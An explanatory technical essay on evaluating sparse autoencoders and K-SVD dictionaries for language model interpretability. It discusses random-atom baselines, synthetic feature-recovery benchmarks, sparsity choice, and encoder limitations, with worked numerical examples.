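Another version replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep the number of active latents the same. It scored clearly lower on probing (0.744) and autointerpretability (0.694). Guessing gives 0.5 on the probing tasks, so the random SAE still achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

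Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs are stronger baselines, because the rest of each one trains normally. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and a later revision describes three kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, the atoms are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's directions are random and never change, while the atoms and the thresholds learn.
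- With a soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. The dictionaries had 73,728 atoms for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma. Causal editing is RAVEL's main score.

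| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieves all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse than a trained SAE at causal editing. The other two come from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. The frozen decoder in the table also uses some information from the data, because its random atoms follow the overall spread of real embeddings.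 With atoms drawn evenly from all directions, it explains only 43% of the variance.

"Match" is also too strong for some of these results. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether trained SAEs beat the baselines, with three seeds for each. The trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at one-latent probing in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. In the other 19 probing and editing comparisons, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the methods perform equally well. For the headline probing result, the 90% interval for the trained SAE's advantage runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so with so few seeds, the data are compatible with either no advantage or a fairly large one.

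Layer 12 is also one of the better cases for the baselines on probing. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.806 and the best baseline scores 0.758. For JumpReLU, the corresponding scores are 0.813 and 0.736.

Causal editing shows the opposite pattern. On layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.512 and every baseline scores between 0.49 and 0.51. The measure averages success at changing one attribute with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. All of these SAEs, including the trained one, may therefore be failing in much the same way. A tie on this measure would look like a shared limit, but it wouldn't be evidence that the methods work well.

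### Are the soft-frozen atoms really random?

Two of the three headline results come from the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how much that decoder can learn. Each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37°. At that limit, the starting direction accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the atom's squared length, and the remaining 36% can be learned.

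Korznikov and colleagues argue that this is too little to find real features. In 2304 dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The researchers calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any given feature lies within 37° of even one of the 73,728 starting directions, and an atom that starts farther away could not line up with the feature.

This is correct, but an atom can be useful without lining up with a feature. Let f be a feature's direction and s a random start perpendicular to it. The atom 0.8s + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, about 30 times the typical value for two random directions in this space. One such atom can capture 36% of the feature's squared length. Ten of them with different random starts, each with coefficient 1/6, add up to the whole of f plus ten small random parts. Those parts mostly do not reinforce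 one another, and their combined squared length is about

10 × (0.8/6)² ≈ 0.18.

The ten atoms together therefore capture about 82% of the feature. The ten best atoms in a completely frozen random dictionary of this size would capture about 7%. With 160 latents active at once, an SAE could use several atoms for some features.

The encoder can also learn any direction, so a soft-frozen SAE can detect a feature accurately even if its atom for that feature is mostly random. Since autointerpretability depends only on when a latent fires, the score of 0.87 is not so surprising. Like the result from shuffling the atoms, it shows that autointerpretability is a weak test of an SAE's atoms, but not that an SAE can score this high without learning.

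Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which let us check how much the free part matters. The table adds their results for completely frozen atoms and for unrestricted atoms, both with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Share of squared length free | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
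| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The objection is largely right for reconstruction and causal editing. Freeing 10% of the squared length raises variance explained from 0.43 to 0.69 and the causal editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. Because this small free part accounts for much of the performance, a soft-frozen SAE is better described as lightly trained than as random.

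The objection fails for one-latent probing. Completely frozen atoms do at least as well as soft-frozen ones, so what the atoms learned in their free part cannot explain why the gap to a trained SAE is small. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. That is plausible, but the frozen-decoder SAE's encoder was trained and could have learned some of the concepts.

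Ordinary SAEs may behave rather like soft-frozen ones early in training. A JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its atoms had moved little from their random starts, and 86% by the end. Korznikov and colleagues take this as support for the idea that SAEs reduce their error mainly by slightly adjusting random atoms, but they say they have not confirmed the mechanism. The atoms' later movement could still affect which features they represent.

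### SAEs on models with random weights

A different control randomises the language model rather than the SAE. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a score meant to reflect what a model has learned should be lower for it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used trained models, models at the very start of training, and models whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size.

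In many settings, the SAEs had similar autointerpretability and variance explained whether the model was trained or random. To check the autointerpretability test, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for each token instead of its usual one. Autointerpretability fell almost to chance, so the test can detect a complete absence of structure.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse before any model processes it. Each word is absent from most positions, and a random network preserves much of this pattern. If an input is Dz, with z a sparse code, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the dictionary but not the sparse code, which an SAE may recover. Heap and colleagues found that random networks might also make their inputs somewhat sparser, but they did not establish which effect dominates.

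On this account, the SAE on a random model finds real properties of the text that the model did not have to learn. These properties are also simpler than those found in trained models. Latents in random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The average autointerpretability score does not reflect this difference.

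The effect also depends on the model and the data. Small randomised models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues point out that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models. In earlier work on chess, SAEs also found much more structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs learn something extra from trained models.

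This control would be easy to add to the K-SVD comparison. If DB-KSVD and SAEs also had similar autointerpretability on a randomised Gemma, the similarity would come at least partly from the text.

### What a tie means when the floor is high

A tie between two methods means little if the measure can't distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones. On one-latent sparse probing, a trained SAE and one with frozen random atoms differ by about 0.03 on layer 12 of Gemma, roughly the standard deviation across seeds. Two trained methods would probably tie on this measure even if one had found much better atoms, so a tie is hardly evidence that their atoms are equally good.

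For such a measure, the probability of agreement if there is no limit might be 0.85, instead of the 0.6 used in the earlier Bayes' rule example. Agreement would then raise the probability of a limit only from 0.30 to 0.31.

A tie between DB-KSVD and an SAE on causal editing is more informative, at least on layer 12, where completely frozen atoms score 0.17 below trained ones and repeated scoring varies very little. If both methods do well, both have learned useful atoms. But a soft-frozen SAE does equally well, so the tie doesn't show that the atoms are close to the best possible, or even that training has moved them far from random directions. Of all the metrics, reconstruction most reliably separates trained SAEs from partly random ones, but good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features.

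On Gemma, the methods do not tie on autointerpretability; DB-KSVD scores lower. Soft-freezing an SAE's decoder lowers its score on this metric by only about 0.03, so the methods may differ more than the plotted scores suggest.

None of this shows that K-SVD and SAEs are far from a limit. A high floor makes agreement between them less informative, whether or not better dictionaries exist. To make the comparison informative, researchers could score a floor for each method alongside the trained dictionaries. For DB-KSVD, the floor could be a random dictionary that the algorithm never updates, with matching pursuit finding the codes. The margin for equivalence should be well below the gap between the floor and the trained dictionary. A margin of 0.03 on one-latent probing, for example, would be too large because it would count the frozen-decoder SAE as equal to the fully trained one.

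## Measure recovery where the true features are known

A dictionary can score well on SAEBench even when its atoms have barely moved from random directions. Researchers can compare atoms with true features directly by building artificial embeddings from a known dictionary.

### Building the data and scoring recovery

To build artificial embeddings, a researcher first draws a set of true feature directions. For each embedding, a random process then chooses which features are active and how strong each one is, and the embedding is the sum:

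y = z₁c₁f₁ + z₂c₂f₂ + … + z_N c_N f_N.

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength, and zᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. The method being tested receives only the embeddings. The assumption y ≈ Dx holds exactly when the atoms are the true features.

The simplest way to measure recovery is to find, for each true feature, the atom with the highest cosine similarity to it. Researchers report the average of these similarities or the share of features above a threshold such as 0.8. A weakness of this measure is that one atom can count for several features. Suppose the features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the atoms are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first atom is the best match for both features, so the average is 0.71, even though the dictionary contains neither feature and the second atom is orthogonal to both.

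The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by pairing each atom with at most one feature. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total absolute cosine similarity, and the score is the average over the pairs. In the example, it is (0.71 + 0)/2, or about 0.35. If there are fewer atoms than features, the average covers only the paired features, so a dictionary of 4,096 atoms could score a perfect 1 while missing three quarters of 16,384 features.

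Neither measure considers the codes. For those, researchers treat each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. If a feature is active in 100 embeddings and its latent fires in 120, including 90 of the right ones, then its precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.9. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82.

### Equal scores, unequal recovery

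Korznikov and colleagues built artificial embeddings from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so the width and sparsity matched the data.

In one version of the data, all features were equally common. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

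The first three designs choose active latents differently, yet they got similar scores and failed in the same way. TopK, a closely related method, found nearly every feature in the same kind of data, so the similar results were not a sign that these methods were close to a limit.

In the other version, features fired at rates from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000, with a long tail of rare ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7–9%. All four recovered mostly common features. Even if the data are unrealistic, this one case is enough to show that inferring a limit from equal reconstruction scores can be wrong.

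The firing rates help explain the tie. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If TopK recovered mainly the most common features, its dictionary covered almost all the feature activity in the data, yet it explained no more variance than the others. The unexplained 29% of the variance would then come mostly from poor codes.

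That is plausible because the active features interfere with one another. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the other active features change each inner product by about 0.46, compared with a typical feature strength of 1. If the encoder rows were the true atoms, a rough calculation for the equal-rate data suggests that only about seven of the 20 latents with the largest values would belong to active features. An SAE can therefore have nearly perfect atoms and still produce bad codes.

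It is less clear why TopK did so well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this. The explanation is slightly surprising because the number of active features varies by sample (usually between about 16 and 24), and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to that. They also warn that TopK's advantage may be an artifact of simple data. On Gemma, partly random TopK SAEs were still competitive with fully trained ones.

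### A larger test with related features

The features in that study were independent of one another, which is unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. It has three properties that the simpler data lack:

- Some features tend to occur together. The generator draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds its threshold.
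- Some features depend on others. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, and a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too. Features with the same parent never occur together.
- Features overlap about as much as one would expect in a language model. On average, each feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to packing a billion features into a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

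In the 3,200-feature study, the corresponding overlap was more than twice as large.

The experiments trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, using five random seeds for every setting. The Matryoshka SAE had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal on most measures. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed best but recovered features poorly.

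They also trained a supervised probe, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples, for each of the 4,096 most common features. These probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the embeddings contain enough information for a linear classifier to detect common features almost perfectly. Missing information and linear detection therefore don't limit F1 to 0.88.

But the gap of 0.09 is an unfair measure of how much an SAE could improve, because the probes had labels and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate decision threshold for each one to maximise its F1. They counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its value was above zero, so even tiny values could be false positives. The two averages may also cover somewhat different features, since one is over latents and the other is over the most common features. Tuning a threshold for each latent in the same way would show how much of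 the gap remains.

The ranking of SAE designs may also depend on the training recipe. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, TopK recovered features best, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.644 at k = 20 and 0.825 at k = 100. Matryoshka came last, with 0.309 and 0.375. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka had the best recovery of the designs they tested, which did not include TopK. Their modified training loss reduces the number of dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two groups also measured recovery differently. A design's poor result in one study therefore does not show the most it can achieve.

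### Compare the errors of the true and learned dictionaries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE architectures and training are the bottleneck, because the features in the benchmark are linear directions and the SAEs still fail to recover them. Another possibility is that the training objective itself favors mixed features, since a dictionary of mixed features can have a lower squared error than the true one when there are too few atoms or too few active ones.

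For example, suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1 when active. In 100 embeddings, the first is active alone in 50, the second alone in 20, and both in 30. The dictionary has two atoms, but each code can use only one.

With the true atoms, the code is exact when one feature is active. When both are active, it misses one of them, which gives a squared error of 1 for each of the 30 embeddings with both features, or 30 in total. Replacing the second atom with (0.71, 0.71) makes the reconstruction of those 30 embeddings exact, but the 20 embeddings with only the second feature now have an error of 0.5 each. The total is 10, a third of the true dictionary's error.

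A dictionary that is too narrow has the same problem. With only one atom, the true feature (1, 0) gives a total error of 50, while (0.71, 0.71) gives 35. A better optimiser would not recover the true features in either case, because they have the larger error. The codes in these examples are the best possible for each dictionary, so the problem affects K-SVD as well as SAEs.

This suggests a control for any artificial test. Compute the error of the true dictionary at the same width and sparsity as the learned one, and compare the two:

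| Result | Likely fault | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The learned dictionary has a lower error | The objective, at this width and sparsity | More atoms, more active atoms or a different loss |
| The true dictionary has a lower error | The search for a solution | A better algorithm, a better start or more training |
| The errors are about equal | Reconstruction cannot tell the dictionaries apart | Another criterion or different data |

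If the learned dictionary has a lower error than the true one, better optimisation of the same objective cannot lead to the true dictionary. It might still lead to a different mixture that is somewhat closer to the truth, so the test does not show that recovery has reached its maximum.

The comparison should use fresh samples, because a learned dictionary can fit chance patterns in its training data. Both dictionaries also need good codes. A poor encoder would inflate the error of the true atoms, and the tester would wrongly attribute that error to the objective. When the dictionary has fewer atoms than there are features, the tester must also choose which true features to include. The most common ones are a sensible default, but another subset could have a lower error.

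### A case where the true dictionary loses

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, made this comparison for dictionaries with the correct width but the wrong sparsity. Their data had 50 features in 100 dimensions, all perpendicular, with about 11 active at a time. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, setting the average number active to 5, 11 or 18.

With 11 active latents, the SAE learned the features exactly. With 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. With 5, every latent included positive components of the features that tend to occur with its own, and negative components of those that tend not to. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a small negative "Harry Potter" component.

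They then built an SAE from the true features, also limited to 5 active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, so the wrong features scored much better on the training objective than the true ones.

The test slightly favored the trained SAE, which could learn a constant vector to add to every reconstruction, while the true dictionary's constant was zero. Fitting a constant for the true dictionary would lower its error, but probably by less than 1, which is not enough to close the gap of 2.15. The true dictionary had no disadvantage in its codes, because keeping the largest coefficients is optimal when atoms are perpendicular.

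Two further results support this explanation. In a smaller experiment, with 5 features and an average of 2 active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the true solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average, and training moved it away from that solution. They also proved that when an SAE is allowed too few active latents, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will tend to move away from it, wherever training starts.

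Another experiment shows the opposite fault, a failed search. An SAE started training with an average of 2 active latents, and this was gradually raised to the correct 11. It still ended up with many wrong features, although the true dictionary would have had almost no error at 11 active latents. A better algorithm could therefore have helped. An SAE that started with 20 active latents and came down to 11 did find the right features.

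These results matter for the K-SVD comparison because nobody knows how many features are active in a typical Gemma embedding. If the number is higher than the values of k that Valentin and colleagues tested, both methods were minimising an error that mixing features together reduces, which could explain their similar scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

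They suggest looking for the right sparsity, without knowing the features, by calculating the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms and choosing the k that minimises it. The idea is that atoms that mix features share components and so overlap more. In their artificial data, the minimum was at the true sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, the k chosen this way coincided with the best sparse probing results.

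The DB-KSVD dictionaries with 4,096 atoms had the most near-duplicates at small k. This is consistent with k being too low, but the algorithm may also produce near-duplicates for other reasons. Repeating the calculation for both methods over a wider range of k would be an easy first check.

### Are SAE architectures at fault?

The SAEs on SynthSAEBench had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so even an SAE that perfectly learned the 4,096 most common features would have missed the other 12,288. The benchmark sets each feature's nominal firing rate to at least 0.0005. At those rates, at least six of the missing features would be active in each embedding on average. An SAE can reduce the resulting reconstruction error by mixing missing features into the latents it has.

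Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the objective rewards mixtures at this width. They consider this part of the problem to solve, not a flaw in the test, because SAEs for language models are also likely to have fewer latents than the model has features. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes the failure harder to attribute to the architecture. K-SVD with the same number of atoms would minimise the same squared error, so its objective would also reward mixtures.

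Some of their results suggest that the training objective is part of the problem. The Matryoshka SAE recovered features best despite reconstructing badly, and the SAE with the best reconstruction recovered them poorly. When they made the features more strongly correlated, most designs explained more variance but their F1 fell slightly. If poor optimisation were the only problem, better reconstruction would probably coincide with better recovery more often.

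Other results do point to the architecture or its training. Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs had many nearly inactive latents at low k, and changing the training loss reduced the number in the Matryoshka SAE. In the 3,200-feature study, three of the four SAE designs failed even with the right width and sparsity.

*SynthSAEBench* does not report the reconstruction error of the true dictionary, so it lacks the decisive comparison with trained SAEs. A good starting point would be the oracle from Chanin's audit, which uses the 4,096 most common true features and their exact strengths. If a trained SAE had a lower error than this oracle at the same average sparsity, better optimisation could not bring it to these features. If the oracle had the lower error, training would be at least partly responsible for the SAE's failure to recover them.

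A second useful experiment would be to train dictionaries with all 16,384 atoms, about 34 of them active at a time. The true dictionary would then fit the data almost perfectly, so mixtures could no longer improve the fit much by compensating for missing features. Any large remaining failure would have to come mainly from the encoder or the search.

The 3,200-feature study can't settle this question either. For equal firing rates, the text gives the variance explained by the three failing designs, but the figure for TopK appears only in a plot. If the TopK SAE had a much lower error, the other three were stuck in poor solutions. Otherwise, training to reduce the error did little to push them toward the true features.

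### Which benchmark scores track recovery

Artificial data can also show whether the scores used on language models measure recovery. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels each, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. In the sparse probing test, for example, a task might be to detect whether a certain feature is active, or whether at least one of two features is. Chanin calculated the rank correlation between each score and the SAEs' MCC.

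| Test | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.48, 0.68, 0.87 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |

These tasks concern the 4,096 most common features, which Chanin assumes are roughly the ones that an SAE of that width learns.

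Sparse probing does best. It also passes a sensible control, because its correlation with MCC is much weaker, between 0.01 and 0.23, for single features outside the first 4,096. But in versions of the benchmark where features were more common or varied more in strength, probing scores for the outside features also rose with MCC, probably because a probe can detect those features through related latents.

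Sparse probing can also reach its ceiling long before recovery is complete. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two dictionaries could therefore both score near 100% but differ considerably in how well their atoms match the true features. A researcher could easily mistake this ceiling of the test for a limit of the methods.

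Sparse probing tracks F1 less well. For single features, the correlation was 0.31 when the probe used one latent and −0.22 when it used 16. The probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so it can ignore weak false positives that lower F1. Good probing accuracy is therefore better evidence of well-aligned atoms than of accurate codes.

Spurious correlation removal is much less reliable. With ten latents removed, its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with MCC, but the perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, better dictionaries tended to score worse. The correlation for ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across modified versions of the data, although each value came from only five SAEs.

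Chanin could not validate autointerpretability or RAVEL this way, because autointerpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a language model to intervene on. Of the six measures in the K-SVD comparison, only sparse probing has reasonably good support from this test.

### Limits of artificial data, and the missing K-SVD run

A method that works on artificial data may still fail on a language model. All of these benchmarks assume that features are fixed directions whose contributions add up. Some real features may have a different shape, or relate to one another in ways that nobody has thought to include. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or how much they overlap.

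They argue that a design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. This is plausible for SynthSAEBench, but artificial data can also be harder than real data, as in the 3,200-feature study. The quantity k·ln(m/k) indicates roughly how many dimensions sparse recovery needs. In that study it is about 101, and the data have only 100 dimensions. For Gemma with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, it is about 106, and the embeddings have 2,304 dimensions. Failure to find the right codes in the artificial data is therefore weak evidence about Gemma.

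None of these studies tested K-SVD. The matching pursuit SAE on SynthSAEBench uses a similar coding step but learns its atoms by gradient descent, so K-SVD may not share its poor recovery. Valentin and colleagues did not compare K-SVD with an SAE in their own artificial test.

The missing experiment would take little compute. SynthSAEBench can generate 300,000 samples per second on one GPU, so generating as many embeddings as DB-KSVD used on Gemma would take about nine seconds. The shortest training run on Gemma took minutes. The comparison should include dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms, several values of k around the true average of 34, and the error of the true dictionary when its codes are computed with the same matching pursuit. MCC would be especially useful for K-SVD because its one-to-one pairing penalises near-duplicate atoms.

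If K-SVD and an SAE had similar reconstruction errors but very different MCC, their agreement on Gemma would be little evidence of which features they found. If both had lower errors than the true dictionary, their shared objective would favor a dictionary other than the true one. If both had higher errors, a better algorithm could improve on them.

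## Test the encoder and the dictionary separately

On Gemma, DB-KSVD and the SAEs used different atoms and different coding methods, so they could tie even if one had better atoms and the other had better codes.

### A two-by-two test

To separate the two effects, a researcher can score each dictionary with each coding method. The values below are invented, but they show what a tie could hide:

| Variance explained | One-pass encoder | Matching pursuit |
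|---|---|---|
| SAE dictionary | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| K-SVD dictionary | 0.74 | 0.80 |

In this example, the SAE's atoms score 0.06 higher than the other dictionary's with either coding method, and matching pursuit adds 0.06 to either dictionary's score. Comparing each dictionary only with its usual coding method would miss both differences, because those two pairings tie at 0.80. The SAE's atoms reach 0.86 with matching pursuit, so neither method is at a limit.

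Real results may be less clear, because training adapts the atoms to a coding method. If each dictionary did best with the coding method it was trained with, neither would be better in general.

A fair test also has to settle several details:

- K-SVD has no encoder, so the researcher has to freeze its atoms and train one, as Korznikov and colleagues did for random atoms. The SAE's dictionary should get a new encoder with the same training.
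- Matching pursuit can pick the same atom more than once. Valentin and colleagues limit the number of different atoms, while some other versions limit the number of steps. The test should use one rule throughout.
- Forbidding negative coefficients only at test time would handicap K-SVD, which learned its atoms with them. The researcher could instead add the opposite of every atom and allow only positive coefficients, which leaves K-SVD's codes essentially unchanged. The fair opponent is then an SAE with twice as many latents.
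- SAEs add a constant vector to every reconstruction. Either both dictionaries should have one or neither should.

The selection rule in the DB-KSVD paper omits the absolute value, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. If followed literally, the rule would produce almost no negative coefficients, but about half of the coefficients in the image experiments were negative.

The image experiments fill the matching pursuit column of the table. With that coding method, K-SVD's atoms explained more variance, but the SAE's atoms did better on sparse probing. The language experiments tested each dictionary only with its usual coding method. Scoring the SAE dictionaries on Gemma with matching pursuit would be an easy next step, because the SAEs are public and matching pursuit needs no training.

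The difference between the two columns roughly estimates the amortisation gap, but may underestimate it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* defines the gap relative to an optimal sparse code, which matching pursuit does not always find.

### Why a one-pass encoder must sometimes fail

O'Neill and colleagues proved that no one-pass encoder can be right for every sparse code. The theorem has a short proof. Let wᵢⱼ be the value the encoder gives latent j when only feature i is active, with strength 1. A correct encoder must have wᵢᵢ = 1 for every feature i.

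Now suppose features i and j are both active with strength 1. The encoder is linear before its threshold, so latent i receives wᵢᵢ + wⱼᵢ = 1 + wⱼᵢ. The right answer is 1, so wⱼᵢ must be 0. The same holds for every pair, so the matrix of these values is the m × m identity, which has rank m. But the encoder computes these values from an embedding with only d entries, so the matrix has rank at most d. Since d is smaller than m, no such encoder exists.

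TopK and JumpReLU do not avoid the problem, because they don't change the values they keep. Adding an offset also doesn't help if the values have to be right at every strength.

The theorem requires exact coefficients for every possible code, so an encoder that picks the right atoms almost every time but gets the coefficients slightly wrong still counts as a failure. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that one-pass encoders recover most randomly drawn codes when their weights start close to the true dictionary. Those results are compatible with the theorem, which rules out only perfect recovery.

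### What richer encoders gained

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. In one experiment they gave every method the true dictionary, so only the coding method differed, and used MCC to compare the estimated codes with the true ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer to the encoder, scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder. Optimising each code separately, starting from the SAE's codes, scored highest.

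In another experiment, the methods had to learn the atoms too. Sparse coding, which optimises the codes iteratively, beat the SAE by about 10% on both the codes and the atoms. The MLP's codes were only slightly better than the SAE's, but its atoms were about 10% better. The encoder used during training can therefore affect which atoms a method learns, and swapping encoders afterwards would leave those atoms unchanged.

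Part of sparse coding's advantage may come from negative coefficients. O'Neill and colleagues say they drew the true coefficients from a standard normal distribution, which would make half of them negative. Their sparse coding method can return negative values, but an encoder that ends in ReLU cannot.

They also trained an SAE, a sparse coding model and an MLP, each with 16,896 atoms, on embeddings from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. In an autointerpretability test of 500 randomly chosen latents per method, the median F1 score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the MLP.

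O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretable features do not require a simple encoder. The MLP result supports this, but sparse coding, a more powerful method, scored no better than the SAE. They attribute this to poor training, which is plausible but untested.

The MLP's high score also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses these features. The MLP encoder has about 149 million weights, compared with 13 million for the SAE encoder. An encoder this large could combine information in the embedding into a neat concept that GPT-2 never forms. Such a latent would still get a high autointerpretability score, because the score depends only on when the latent fires.

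### Matching pursuit inside an SAE

A matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) falls between the two methods. It finds its codes by matching pursuit, without encoder weights, and learns its atoms by gradient descent. Unlike K-SVD, it picks the atom with the largest positive inner product, so its coefficients are almost never negative.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 1000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the images best at every sparsity they tested. When they fixed k at 10 and widened the dictionary, MP-SAE kept improving after the other SAEs had stopped.

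Four SAE designs levelled off on the same data, and someone who had tested only those four might have wrongly concluded that 10 atoms per image could do no better. The data were small images, not language model embeddings, but Costa and colleagues also found better reconstruction on embeddings from four vision models, including DINOv2 and CLIP.

On MNIST, MP-SAE's dictionary was more coherent than those of the other SAEs, but the atoms it used together for one image were less coherent. This makes sense because once matching pursuit subtracts an atom's contribution, a near-copy of that atom can reconstruct little of what remains. The near-duplicate atoms in DB-KSVD may therefore come from its coding method rather than from how it updates atoms. If so, its dictionaries could do badly with a one-pass encoder, which might activate several near-duplicates at once.

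Each step of matching pursuit also lowers the squared reconstruction error, by exactly a² if the chosen atom has coefficient a. For the earlier embedding (2.2, 1.6), the picks with coefficients 2.6 and 0.64 lower it from 7.4 to 0.64 and then to 0.23. The error falls by a² even if the atom is unrelated to any real feature.

### Features arranged in a hierarchy

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper, tests MP-SAE on features arranged in a tree, where "dog" might have "poodle" and "terrier" below it. Its definition of a hierarchy requires features on different levels to be perpendicular but allows those on the same level to overlap.

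A small example shows why this could favour matching pursuit. Suppose the dictionary has four atoms: "dog" (1, 0, 0, 0), "poodle" (0, 1, 0, 0), "terrier" (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) and the unrelated "outdoors" (0, 0, 0, 1). An embedding with "dog" at strength 2, "terrier" at 1 and "outdoors" at 0.5 is (2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5). Its inner product is 2 with "dog", 0.8 with "poodle", 1 with "terrier" and 0.5 with "outdoors".

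If the encoder rows were the atoms themselves, a TopK SAE with k = 3 would pick "dog", "terrier" and "poodle", because "poodle" scores higher than "outdoors". Matching pursuit picks "dog" and then "terrier". Subtracting "terrier" reduces the score for "poodle" to zero, so it correctly picks "outdoors" third. A trained encoder could solve this example because there are only as many atoms as dimensions, but O'Neill and colleagues proved that it could not solve every such case with more features than dimensions.

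The experiment varied how much features on the same level overlapped, then checked whether the learned atoms had the right overlaps within each level and none between levels. The paper reports that only MP-SAE preserved both patterns and even SAEs trained with a hierarchical objective did not.

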